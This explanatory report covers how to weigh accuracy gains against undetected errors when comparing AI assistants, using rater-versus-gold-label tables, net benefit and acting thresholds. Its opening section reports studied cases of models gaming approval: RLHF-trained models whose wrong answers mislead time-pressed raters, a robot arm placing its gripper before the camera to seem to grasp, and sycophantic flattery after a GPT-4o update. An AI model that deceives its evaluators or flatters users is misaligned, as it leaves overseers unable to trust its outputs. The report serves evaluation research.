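# Weighing accuracy gains against added undetected errors in AI assistants

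## The four outcomes of a checked answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT use a language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text, to answer questions and write programs. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and users often check them before acting. For example, a programmer might run the code on a few inputs, or a student might look up a date. Developers also pay raters to judge a sample of a model's answers, and they use these judgements to compare models and to train the next one.

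Checking catches some wrong answers and misses others. Replacing one model with another can therefore change both how often answers are right and how often a wrong answer passes the check. Suppose a new model is right more often than the old one, but raters also approve a larger share of its wrong answers. Whether the new model is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to catch one.

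### Training on approval

Preference training could plausibly produce such a mixed result. It trains a model on human judgements of its outputs, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better, and use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any answer by how much people would be expected to like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots, and *Training language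 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. Preference training is now one of several training stages. Another rewards the model for passing an automatic check, such as a set of software tests.

The preferred answer doesn't have to be right in any of these steps. Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters short of time also take shortcuts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that raters approved more wrong answers after models had been trained this way. They also cite earlier evidence that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model fitted to those verdicts has the same weakness, so it can give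 a high score to a wrong answer that looks right to someone in a hurry.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its behaviour from video clips. The arm learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The developers solved the problem by improving the check. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

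*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes one such fault, sycophancy, more common. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper analyses an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Under weak pressure, agreement with a false belief becomes more frequent if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough. The shift also scales with q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model agreed before this training, so the shift is small for a model that almost never agreed.

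The mathematics holds for any trait one can mark in an answer, which would include being persuasively wrong, provided that the reward model scores such answers above the alternatives. Whether it does has to be tested. Accuracy can still rise, because raters catch many errors and right answers therefore tend to score well too. The same round of training can make a model right more often and its remaining errors harder to spot.

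OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. The account is evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it concerns agreeableness and gives no figures for accuracy, so it doesn't establish anything about undetected factual errors.

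### Gold labels and blinded raters

Counting the errors that raters miss requires a second, more reliable verdict on whether an answer is correct. This verdict is called the gold label, and the evaluation treats it as true. Gold labels usually cost too much to obtain for every answer, so developers rely on quicker raters.

Wen and colleagues took their gold labels from two existing datasets, QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages, and three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct choice for each question. APPS consists of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as right only if it passed every test for its problem. The raters had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Gold labels can also be wrong, because a test suite can miss a fault and careful readers can agree on a mistake.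 Any such error carries over into the quantities defined below.

Raters should also not know which model wrote an answer. Someone who expects the new model to be better may approve more of its answers, and the comparison would then measure that expectation. Wen and colleagues hid the model's identity and never showed a rater the same question twice, since people may judge a question better the second time. Raters reported their confidence that an answer was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval. An undecided rater therefore counted as rejecting the answer. A different cut-off would move answers between the columns of the table below.

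### The two-by-two table

Each answer has one verdict from the gold label and one from the rater, so it falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for shares of all answers.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right by the gold label** | Approved right answer (*a*) | Wrongly rejected answer (*c*) |
| **Wrong by the gold label** | Undetected error (*b*) | Detected error (*d*) |

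Ordinary users produce all four outcomes. Someone who asks how many grams there are in eight ounces of flour, reads 227 and goes on baking has approved a right answer. An error goes undetected when a user reads that a shop accepts returns for 30 days, believes it, and turns up too late because the limit is 14. If an assistant says that a museum opens on Mondays and the user sees on the museum's website that it is closed, the user has detected the error with a minute's checking. A user who reads that a tomato is botanically a berry, thinks this absurd and discards the answer has wrongly rejected a right one.

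The same mistake can fall in either cell of the bottom row, depending on how visible it is. In one programming problem that Wen and colleagues used, cinema tickets cost 25 roubles, customers in a queue hold notes of 25, 50 or 100, and the program must decide whether a clerk who starts without change can serve everyone in order. The model wrote a wrong program both before and after RLHF. The earlier program contained lines that could reach outside the list of customers, and raters spotted them easily. The later program had no such obvious sign of error and passed all five tests that the raters wrote.

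Four further quantities follow from the cells:

- Accuracy, *A* = *a* + *c*, is the share of all answers that are right by the gold label.
- The approval rate, *H* = *a* + *b*, is the share of all answers that raters accept as right.
- The rater error rate, *E* = *b* + *c*, is the share of all answers on which the rater's verdict differs from the gold label.
- The false-approval rate, *f* = *b*/(*b* + *d*), is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Studies often call it the human false positive rate.

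Some models decline to answer certain questions, and the table has no cell for that. Unless stated otherwise, a declined answer scores zero from here on, a convention that treats it as neither useful nor harmful. When a model answers every question, the four shares add up to one.

In that case a reader can recover all four cells from a study that publishes only *A*, *H* and *E*. Adding *H* and *E* and subtracting *A* leaves 2*b*, so *b* = (*H* + *E* − *A*)/2. Similarly, *a* = (*A* + *H* − *E*)/2 and *c* = (*A* + *E* − *H*)/2, and *d* is whatever remains. This works only if all three figures describe the same set of answers.

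### An example with 1,000 answers

In this example with invented numbers, an old and a new model each answer all of the same 1,000 questions, and blinded raters judge the answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved right answers | 540 | 640 |
| Wrongly rejected answers | 60 | 60 |
| Undetected errors | 120 | 165 |
| Detected errors | 280 | 135 |
| Accuracy (*A*) | 60% | 70% |
| Approval rate (*H*) | 66% | 80.5% |
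| Rater error rate (*E*) | 18% | 22.5% |
| False-approval rate (*f*) | 30% | 55% |

The new model gives 700 right answers, up from 600, and raters approve all of the extra 100. Its wrong answers fall from 400 to 300, but raters approve 165 of them, up from 120. Users who accept whatever the raters would accept therefore get 100 more right answers and 45 more wrong ones. Net benefit, a measure from diagnostic testing, combines the two changes into one figure once someone has decided how heavily to weigh an undetected error.

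The false-approval rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. It is easy to confuse with the share of approved answers that are wrong, *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is what a user who has just accepted an answer wants to know. That share is 18% for the old model (120 out of 660) and 20.5% for the new model (165 out of 805). It rises by little more than two percentage points while *f* nearly doubles, because the new model also produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

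Automatic checkers show the same difference. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, writes a checker's pass rate as accuracy plus the share of answers that are wrong but pass, which is *H* = *A* + (1 − *A*)*f* in this report's notation. The formula assumes that the checker passes every right answer. Human raters reject some right answers, so their pass rate is found by also subtracting *c*. If *f* is constant, the formula implies that wrong answers make up a larger share of passed answers on problems the model seldom solves. When human experts re-examined solutions that a checker had passed, they judged 28% wrong in the group of problems that had needed the fewest attempts and 49% wrong in the group that had needed the most.

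A rise in *f* also does not necessarily mean that any answer has become more convincing. Suppose the new model corrected 100 of the errors that raters had caught in the old model's answers and left every other answer unchanged. It would then have 300 wrong answers, 120 of them undetected, and *f* would rise from 30% to 40% with no additional undetected errors. In the table, however, the new model's undetected errors increased in number as well as in proportion. To keep corrected errors from shifting the false-approval rate in their comparison, Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that both models had answered wrongly.

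## Why accuracy and approval do not settle the question

In the example with 1,000 answers, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and the approval rate from 66% to 80.5%. Those four numbers are consistent with undetected errors either falling by almost three quarters or increasing fivefold, though a reader who saw only them would probably call the new model better.

### The range of possible undetected errors

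In the two-by-two table, accuracy *A* is the total of the top row and the approval rate *H* is the total of the left column. These totals don't determine the four cells without one more number. Given *b*, the share of undetected errors, the other cells are *a* = *H* − *b*, *c* = *A* − *H* + *b* and *d* = 1 − *A* − *b*.

No cell can be negative, and this limits *b*. Undetected errors cannot outnumber the approved answers or the wrong answers, so *b* is at most *H* and at most 1 − *A*. There is also a lower limit. If raters approve more answers than the model got right, at least the excess must be wrong, so *b* is at least *H* − *A*. Together:

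max(0, *H* − *A*) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*H*, 1 − *A*)

For the old model, *b* could be anywhere from 6%, if raters approve all 600 right answers and 60 wrong ones, to 40%, if they approve all 400 wrong answers and 260 right ones. The new model's range is 10.5% to 30%. Undetected errors may therefore have risen by as much as 24 percentage points or fallen by as much as 29.5.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive equivalent limits for people who choose between two options after seeing an AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and the person follows seven of its recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, every final decision is correct. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and four right ones, only 40% of the decisions are correct. The range narrows as the AI becomes more accurate, since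 there are fewer wrong recommendations to follow. Even so, if a model is right 98% of the time, its undetected errors could rise tenfold, from 0.2% to 2% of its answers, with no change in its accuracy.

A pilot study shows why it matters which recommendations people approve. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications, and the AI's recommendation was right for eight of them. Some participants also saw the financial return that the AI predicted for each option. They tended to follow the AI more often than the others did, especially when it was wrong. The results are preliminary, but neither the AI's accuracy, which was the same for everyone, nor the overall rate of following it would have shown that the increase was larger when the AI was wrong.

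Social scientists have the same difficulty when they know what share of a county is Republican and what share is vaccinated, but not how many Republicans are vaccinated. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, note that such overall shares alone often leave a wide range of possible answers. Narrowing that range requires finer data or another assumption.

Finer data could be separate totals for easy and hard questions. Suppose the old model got 480 of 500 easy questions right and raters approved 490 of those answers, while it got 120 of 500 hard questions right and raters approved 170. Then there were 10 to 20 undetected errors on the easy questions and 50 to 170 on the hard ones. The total is between 60 and 190, whereas the overall figures allowed up to 400.

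A natural assumption is that raters approve right answers at least as often as wrong ones. The false-approval rate *f* is then no higher than *H*, so *b* is at most *H*(1 − *A*). This lowers the upper limit on *b* to 26.4% for the old model and about 24.2% for the new one, but *b* could still have risen or fallen. The assumption may also fail for a model whose errors are unusually persuasive. Elzayn and colleagues used individual records for about a million people to support their assumption about the direction of group differences. A developer could similarly test this assumption by collecting gold labels and rater verdicts for a sample of answers, but that sample would also give a direct estimate of *b*.

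### Recovering undetected errors from published figures

Subtracting accuracy from approval removes the approved right answers, which both contain:

*H* − *A* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *c*) = *b* − *c*

Approval *H* minus accuracy *A* equals the rate of undetected errors *b* minus the rate of wrongly rejected answers. The rater error rate *E* is the sum of those two rates, so *b* equals (*E* + *H* − *A*)/2.

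The table shows how far different sets of published figures pin down *b* in the example.

| Published figures | Possible *b*, old model | Possible *b*, new model |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0–40% | 0–30% |
| *A* and *H* | 6–40% | 10.5–30% |
| *A* and *E* | 0–18% | 0–22.5% |
| *A*, *H* and *E* | 12% | 16.5% |
| *A* and *f* | 12% | 16.5% |

The last row uses *b* = *f*(1 − *A*), which holds only if *f* covers all of a model's errors. The false-approval rates that Wen and colleagues published cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they cannot be used in this formula. Their other three figures (accuracy, approval and rater error) can be combined because they are estimates for the full range of questions. For each set of 250 questions, the researchers drew 200 from those that both models got right or both got wrong, and 50 from those that only one got right. They then reweighted the verdicts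 to produce these estimates.

Rounding can matter when undetected errors are rare. If a study rounds *A*, *H* and *E* to the nearest percentage point, the calculated *b* can be off by up to 0.75 points.

Schoeffer and colleagues solve the same equations for a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues on explanations of AI recommendations. The AI was right in 67.4% of cases. Participants who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of its recommendations, and 61.5% of their decisions were correct. It follows that they accepted wrong recommendations in 28.5% of all cases and overrode right ones in 10%. They caught a wrong recommendation in only 4.1% of all cases, so they missed about seven in eight of the AI's errors. Neither the AI's accuracy nor the rate at which people followed it would have shown how many errors they missed.

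The equation for *H* − *A* also implies that when approval rises faster than accuracy, undetected errors must have increased relative to wrongly rejected answers, though not necessarily in number. In the example, approval rises by 14.5 points and accuracy by 10. The 4.5-point difference comes entirely from new undetected errors, because the number of wrongly rejected answers stays at 60.

If the new model had explained its right answers more clearly, raters might have rejected only 15 of the 700 right answers while approving 120 wrong ones, as many as before. They would have approved 685 + 120 = 805 answers, so accuracy and approval would be the same as in the example, but the rater error rate would be 13.5% instead of 22.5%.

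To judge whether training had made a model more misleading, Wen and colleagues looked for approval rising out of proportion to accuracy and for increases in the rater error rate and the false-approval rate. If the gap between approval and accuracy widens and the rater error rate doesn't fall, *b* must have grown, because *b* is half the sum of the gap and the rater error rate. They found both conditions in all three of their main comparisons.

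A shrinking gap between approval and accuracy does not settle the question either. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels instead of on an imitation of human judgement. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well. Raters often said they were unsure, which counted as a rejection. Rejecting a right answer in this way narrows the gap without removing any undetected errors.

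### Three meanings of "fools raters more often"

People who say that a new model fools raters more often than the old one may mean that raters miss a larger share of its errors, that raters miss a larger share of the errors both models make, or that its answers contain more undetected errors overall. Any of these can be true without the other two.

The false-approval rate on a model's own errors measures how likely a rater is to miss an error once the model has made one. This matters to someone deciding how thorough a check needs to be. But the rate is a poor guide to whether a model has become more misleading, because it also depends on which errors the developers have removed.

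When a new model only corrects 100 errors that raters had already caught, *f* rises from 30% to 40% with no new undetected errors. With 300 wrong answers, the new model has more undetected errors than the old model's 120 only if *f* exceeds 120/300, or 40%. At 35%, for instance, it would have 105, which is 15 fewer than before, even though *f* had risen. In the main example *f* is 55%, so undetected errors do increase. In general, they increase only if the new *f* exceeds the old *f* multiplied by (1 − *A*, old)/(1 − *A*, new). When accuracy rises, undetected errors cannot increase unless *f* also rises, but a rise in *f* alone doesn't show that they have increased.

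Comparing the models only on questions that both got wrong shows whether the new model's wrong answers are harder to spot when the questions are the same. In the case with 100 corrections, the models share 300 errors, and raters approve 120 of each model's wrong answers to those questions. The rate is 40% for both, which correctly shows that the new model's wrong answers are no more convincing. The measure is well suited to studying the effects of training, but it leaves out every error that only one of the models makes.

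Those omitted errors can reverse the result. Suppose a different new model corrects 60 errors that raters had missed and 40 that they had caught. Raters had also approved 60 of the old model's wrong answers to another 300 questions. The new model answers these 300 wrongly too, but more persuasively, and raters approve 90 of its answers. The approval rate on shared errors rises from 20% to 30%, while total undetected errors fall from 120 to 90.

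Someone choosing which model to release needs that total because it shows how many wrong answers will get past the check. The table compares the three measures in each case, assuming the new model makes no errors on questions the old one answered correctly.

| Change in the new model | Rate on own errors | Rate on shared errors | Undetected errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 100 errors that raters had caught | 30% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 120 → 120 |
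| Corrects 60 missed and 40 caught errors, and makes the rest more persuasive | 30% → 30% | 20% → 30% | 120 → 90 |
| Main example | 30% → 55% | at most 40% → 55% | 120 → 165 |

The main example doesn't specify which errors the models share, but under this assumption all 300 of the new model's errors are shared. Raters approved at most 120 of the old model's answers to those questions, and they approve 165 of the new model's. They therefore approve at least 45 wrong answers to questions on which they had rejected the old model's answers, which corrections alone cannot explain.

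### Rater errors and errors among approved answers

Two further measures might seem to settle the choice between the models, and both favour the old one in the example. The rater error rate rises from 18% to 22.5%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong, *b*/*H*, from 18.2% to 20.5%.

The rater error rate gives an undetected error and a wrongly rejected answer the same weight. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical kinds of explanation that both leave people with a 40% error rate when the AI itself is right 70% of the time. With the first kind, people follow 30% of the recommendations, all of them right. With the second, they follow 90%, including every wrong recommendation but also twice as many right ones. Which kind is better therefore depends on how much harm the wrong recommendations do.

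Rater error is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. If every answer were obviously wrong and raters rejected them all, the raters' error rate would be zero. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves the right one. But a user who rejects an assistant's wrong answer to an open question usually still has no answer, so catching an error is less useful than getting a right answer.

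The share of approved answers that are wrong doesn't reflect how many right answers the user gets. A model with only ten approved answers in 1,000 would have a perfect score if all ten were right. Someone settling a bet about films might welcome the new model's 100 extra right answers even with 45 more undetected errors, but a nurse looking up drug doses probably wouldn't.

Schoeffer and colleagues also discuss a family of scores, written *F*<sub>β</sub>, that allows for unequal weights. These scores combine precision, the share of approved answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that raters approve:

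*F*<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A smaller β gives more weight to precision. At β = 0.5, one undetected error lowers the score as much as four wrongly rejected answers. The old model has a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 90%, and the new one has 79.5% and 91.4%. The old model scores higher at β = 0.5 (83.3% to 81.6%) and at β = 1 (85.7% to 85.0%), but the new model scores higher at β = 2 (88.8% to 88.2%). The ranking therefore depends on β, and choosing β requires a judgement about what happens to people who act on a wrong answer, which cannot be made from counts of right, wrong, approved and rejected answers.

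## The cost of an undetected error relative to a detected one

The harm from acting on a wrong answer varies by task, but people can often express it as time. Suppose an analyst needs a one-page summary of a company's accounts, which would take her 40 minutes to write herself. An assistant drafts it almost instantly, and she spends 10 minutes checking the draft before deciding whether to use it.

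### What each outcome costs or yields

If the draft is correct and she approves it, she finishes in 10 minutes instead of 40, so the assistant saves her 30 minutes. If she rejects the draft, she has spent 10 minutes checking and still has 40 minutes of writing to do. She then finishes 10 minutes later than she would have without the assistant, whether the draft was wrong or she rejected a correct one by mistake.

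An undetected error also appears to save 30 minutes at first. Later a colleague relies on the wrong figure, someone notices, and several people have to find out where the figure was used and redo their work. If all this takes 630 minutes, the net loss is 600 minutes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the wrong figures in and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst hasn't saved the extra 28 minutes, because whoever finds the errors will have to deal with them.

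The effort of checking depends on the assistant as well as the task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much output a person would have to review in six document-heavy financial services tasks. When a tool didn't state its confidence in its answers, a reviewer had no basis for skipping any and had to check them all. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share of output needing review to 49%, and the errors left after review made up at most 1% of the output in 17 of 20 configurations. Ahuja argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less effort than producing the answer, but not if it takes nearly as much. If the analyst needed 38 minutes to check a draft, approving a correct one would save her only two minutes.

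### From four utilities to one weight

A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. Let *u*<sub>a</sub>, *u*<sub>b</sub>, *u*<sub>c</sub> and *u*<sub>d</sub> be the utilities of an approved right answer, an undetected error, a wrongly rejected answer and a detected error. The average utility of a model's answers is then

*a*·*u*<sub>a</sub> + *b*·*u*<sub>b</sub> + *c*·*u*<sub>c</sub> + *d*·*u*<sub>d</sub>

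Adding the same amount to all four utilities raises every model's average equally, and multiplying them all by a positive number only changes the unit, for instance from hours to minutes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes these operations as shifting the baseline and changing the unit of account. They allow us to set a detected error at 0 and an approved right answer at 1. Two of the four numbers remain free. If an undetected error scores −*h* and a wrongly rejected answer −*g*, then

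*h* = (*u*<sub>d</sub> − *u*<sub>b</sub>)/(*u*<sub>a</sub> − *u*<sub>d</sub>) and *g* = (*u*<sub>d</sub> − *u*<sub>c</sub>)/(*u*<sub>a</sub> − *u*<sub>d</sub>)

and the average score is *a* − *h*·*b* − *g*·*c*.

When every rejection leads to the same fallback, such as doing the task by hand, a wrongly rejected answer is as good as a detected error, so *g* is zero and the score becomes *a* − *h*·*b*, the net benefit. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) analyses a workflow of this kind for professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. The expert reviews the model's work, may ask it to try again, and does the task personally if no attempt is satisfactory.

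The error weight *h* follows directly from the costs. If an approved right answer saves *V*, a rejected answer costs *k* and an undetected error costs *K*, their utilities are *V*, −*k* and −*K*, so

*h* = (*K* − *k*)/(*V* + *k*)

For the analyst, *h* = (600 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 14.75, so it takes almost 15 approved right answers to offset one undetected error. For example, if she saves 1,770 minutes from 59 approved right answers and loses 2,400 to four undetected errors, her net loss is 630 minutes, the same as if she had rejected all 63 answers.

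A score of zero therefore means that the assistant is no better than one whose answers she always rejects. Using the assistant is better than working without one only if its average score exceeds *k*/(*V* + *k*), which is 0.25 here. Strictly, a declined answer is also worth 0.25, since she has nothing to check. Scoring it at zero for simplicity slightly understates the value of declining.

The time spent checking does not affect *h* if it is the same for every answer. If the check takes 20 minutes instead of 10, *V* falls to 20, *k* rises to 20 and *K* rises to 610, and *h* is still 590/40. The assistant becomes less useful, but an undetected error is no worse relative to a detected one. In this case *h* is the later damage divided by the time the task takes by hand, minus one, or 630/40 − 1 = 14.75.

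### Keeping the baseline fixed

All the costs must use the same baseline. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes a survey of 1,150 US desk workers about AI-made work that looks polished but lacks substance. Recipients of such work reported spending an average of 116 minutes on each instance. According to a researcher quoted in AB magazine's *stop the workslop*, that is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. With *V* and *K* still at 30 and 600, *h* would be 3.3 if we took the full 116 minutes as the cost of a rejected answer, and 11.6 if we took only the additional 20.

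Elkan gives an example from banking. A published cost table for loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to the profit lost by refusing a good customer, and 0 to the other two outcomes. The total cost is 6 for one customer with each of the four outcomes, and 0 for four customers who all borrow and repay. But the bank's assets would fall by 4 in the first case and rise by 4 in the second, a difference of 8 rather than 6. The table includes the profit lost by refusing a good customer but omits the profit earned by lending to one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same value.

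An evaluation of assistants would make this mistake if it added up weighted rater errors, *c* + *h*·*b*, and chose the model with the lower total. Because *a* = *A* − *c*, the correct score is

*a* − *h*·*b* = *A* − (*c* + *h*·*b*)

With *h* = 1, the total is the ordinary count of rater errors, which in the example with 1,000 answers is lower for the old model (180) than for the new one (225). Subtracting these totals from the 600 and 700 right answers gives 420 and 475, so the new model is better at this low weight.

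### When rejections lead to different outcomes

The reduction to one weight can fail because a detected error has value of its own. A student who finds the faulty step in a worked solution may understand the method better, whereas one who rejects a correct solution may be left confused. Elkan describes a similar difference in card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer.

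People who wrongly reject an answer may also replace it with a worse one. Someone who doubts an assistant's correct advice about a medicine might follow a friend's wrong advice instead. If that person would have phoned a pharmacist after spotting an error, rejecting the correct advice has done more harm than the detected error would have, and *g* is positive.

The difference can reverse when the fallback is unreliable. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) assume that a person working without the AI is equally accurate on every task. If the questions the model gets wrong also tend to be hard for people, redoing the work will fail more often after a detected error than after a right answer is rejected.

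Detecting an error helps little if the fallback produces another. Tanveer (2026) reports an extreme case in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a small pilot without human reviewers. An AI model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revised every answer that an AI reviewer rejected. When the model reviewed its own work, it rejected 41 wrong answers and 18 right ones. Only nine of the 41 wrong answers were right after revision. The model repeated 15 of the 18 right answers and changed the other three to wrong ones.

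Classification problems often need only one ratio even when the costs after a rejection differ. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, apart from one degenerate case, any four costs reduce to a single number and a constant. The constant depends on how common each class is, so it is the same for two medical tests given to the same patients, whose illnesses don't depend on the test. It generally differs between two assistants, because one gives more right answers than the other. If accuracy changes by Δ*A*, the constant changes by Δ*A*·(*u*<sub>c</sub> − *u*<sub>d</sub>). This change is zero if the fallbacks are equal, so assuming equal fallbacks matters more for assistants than for medical tests.

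When fallbacks do differ, *g* affects a comparison only if the number of wrongly rejected answers changes. In the example with 1,000 answers, that number stays at 60, so *g* doesn't affect which model is better.

### The acting threshold

The error weight also determines how sure a user should be before acting on an answer. Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. With a rejection scored at zero, acting on it has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)·*h*, which is positive when

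*p* > *h*/(1 + *h*)

The right-hand side is the acting threshold. For the analyst, it is 14.75/15.75, or about 94%. If the draft has a 90% chance of being right, she should still write the summary herself. She would lose an average of 33 minutes by using the draft (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 600 = −33), but only 10 by rejecting it.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive the same rule for medical treatment in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. If treating a sick patient yields a profit *P* and treating a healthy one causes a loss *L*, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds *L*/(*L* + *P*). This threshold depends only on the ratio *L*/*P*, which corresponds to *h*.

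*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a similar rule for tests in which the model decides whether to answer. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence above which the model should answer. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. The paper suggests stating *t* in the instructions, because the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users.

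In the example with 1,000 answers, only about four in five approved answers were right, whichever model had written them. With the analyst's costs, that would fall below the threshold for acting on a rater's approval alone, so an ordinary check may be worth little.

Users who are less accurate on their own should accept less certain recommendations from an AI. Bansal and colleagues score a correct decision at 1 and a mistake at −β, and subtract λ for the effort of solving the task by hand. A user should then accept a recommendation when its probability of being right is at least the user's own accuracy minus λ/(1 + β). With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75% for a user who never makes mistakes, which corresponds to *h* = 3. For a user who is right 90% of the time, the penalty for a mistake is the same, but the threshold falls to 65% and *h* to about 1.9 because solving the task by hand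 can also lead to a mistake.

The threshold also depends on whose time is counted. If only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an undetected error are the analyst's, her own *h* is (60 − 10)/40 = 1.25, and acting saves her time on average when the draft is more than 56% likely to be right. For everyone together, the threshold is still 94%. An employer and an employee who agree on how likely a draft is to be right may therefore still disagree about whether acting is worthwhile.

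Developers cannot satisfy every user with one penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training a model with a fixed penalty also fixes its risk tolerance, so the model cannot adapt when a user needs more certainty. The paper's method instead trains models to follow a confidence target given with the question.

### What accuracy and approval assume

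Accuracy and approval also assign a score to each of the four outcomes.

| Measure | Approved right answer | Undetected error | Wrongly rejected answer | Detected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 1 | −*h* | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy counts every wrong answer the same, whether or not anyone catches it. If raters missed all 400 of the old model's errors instead of 120, the loss by the analyst's figures would rise from 1,200 hours to 4,000, but accuracy would not change.

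When answers are scored by rater approval, an undetected error scores the same as an approved right answer, which is equivalent to setting *h* at −1. If raters approved ten more of a model's wrong answers, its score would rise as much as if they had approved ten more right ones. Using the analyst's figures, those ten errors would lose 5,900 more minutes than if they had been caught.

Even a measure of accuracy can reward undetected errors if the grader is unreliable. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

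### When an undetected error is no worse

An undetected error is worse than a detected one only if *K* is greater than *k*. Suppose the analyst's draft gives the wrong founding year in a footnote that nobody reads. She saves 30 minutes and nothing else happens, so *K* = −30 and *h* = (−30 − 10)/40 = −1. The flawed draft is as useful to her as a perfect one, so its approval score is correct.

The premise would be weak if people mostly missed trivial errors. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents in online commerce handle wrong data from their tools, provides some evidence for automated systems. A language model identified 146 cases in which the wrong value would change the business conclusion. The agents' mean retention score, which falls when wrong data damages their work, was 0.408 on these cases and 0.416 on the full benchmark. The damage was therefore not confined to trivial errors,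 although the result does not show which errors people miss.

Detecting an error can also take hours of work. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote that each security report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. A false report could therefore take up to 12 hours of work to reject. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The quality of reports has since improved greatly, but Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that they now arrive at four to five times the 2024 rate.

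Someone who checks an answer for three hours and misses the error loses that time too, so a long check does not by itself make detecting an error worse than missing it. But suppose that disproving an answer takes 180 minutes, while accepting it after a quick look would lead to 60 minutes of later corrections. If an approved right answer saves 30 minutes, *h* = (60 − 180)/(30 + 180), or about −0.57. The user would have lost less time by missing the error, which is a reason to check less thoroughly.

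Errors in the same task can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. One of Ahuja's tasks is to compare the people and companies named in a document with a reference list. Missing a match is a regulatory incident, whereas a false match is only an operational cost. An average *K* would not show a model's shift from false matches to missed ones, so evaluators should count the two kinds of undetected error separately and give each its own weight: *a* − *h*₁·*b*₁ − *h*₂·*b*₂.

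## Net benefit and related measures from diagnostic testing

Medical researchers use the formula *a* − *h*·*b* to judge whether a diagnostic test does more good than harm. An early version appeared in 1884, during a dispute about tornado forecasts.

### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

In that year John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Service, published the results of his tornado predictions for 18 districts of the United States. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) analyses the figures for April. Finley had predicted 25 tornadoes, of which 11 occurred, and had missed three others. He had correctly predicted no tornado 906 times. Of his 934 predictions, 98.2% were right, but someone who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.5% of the time.

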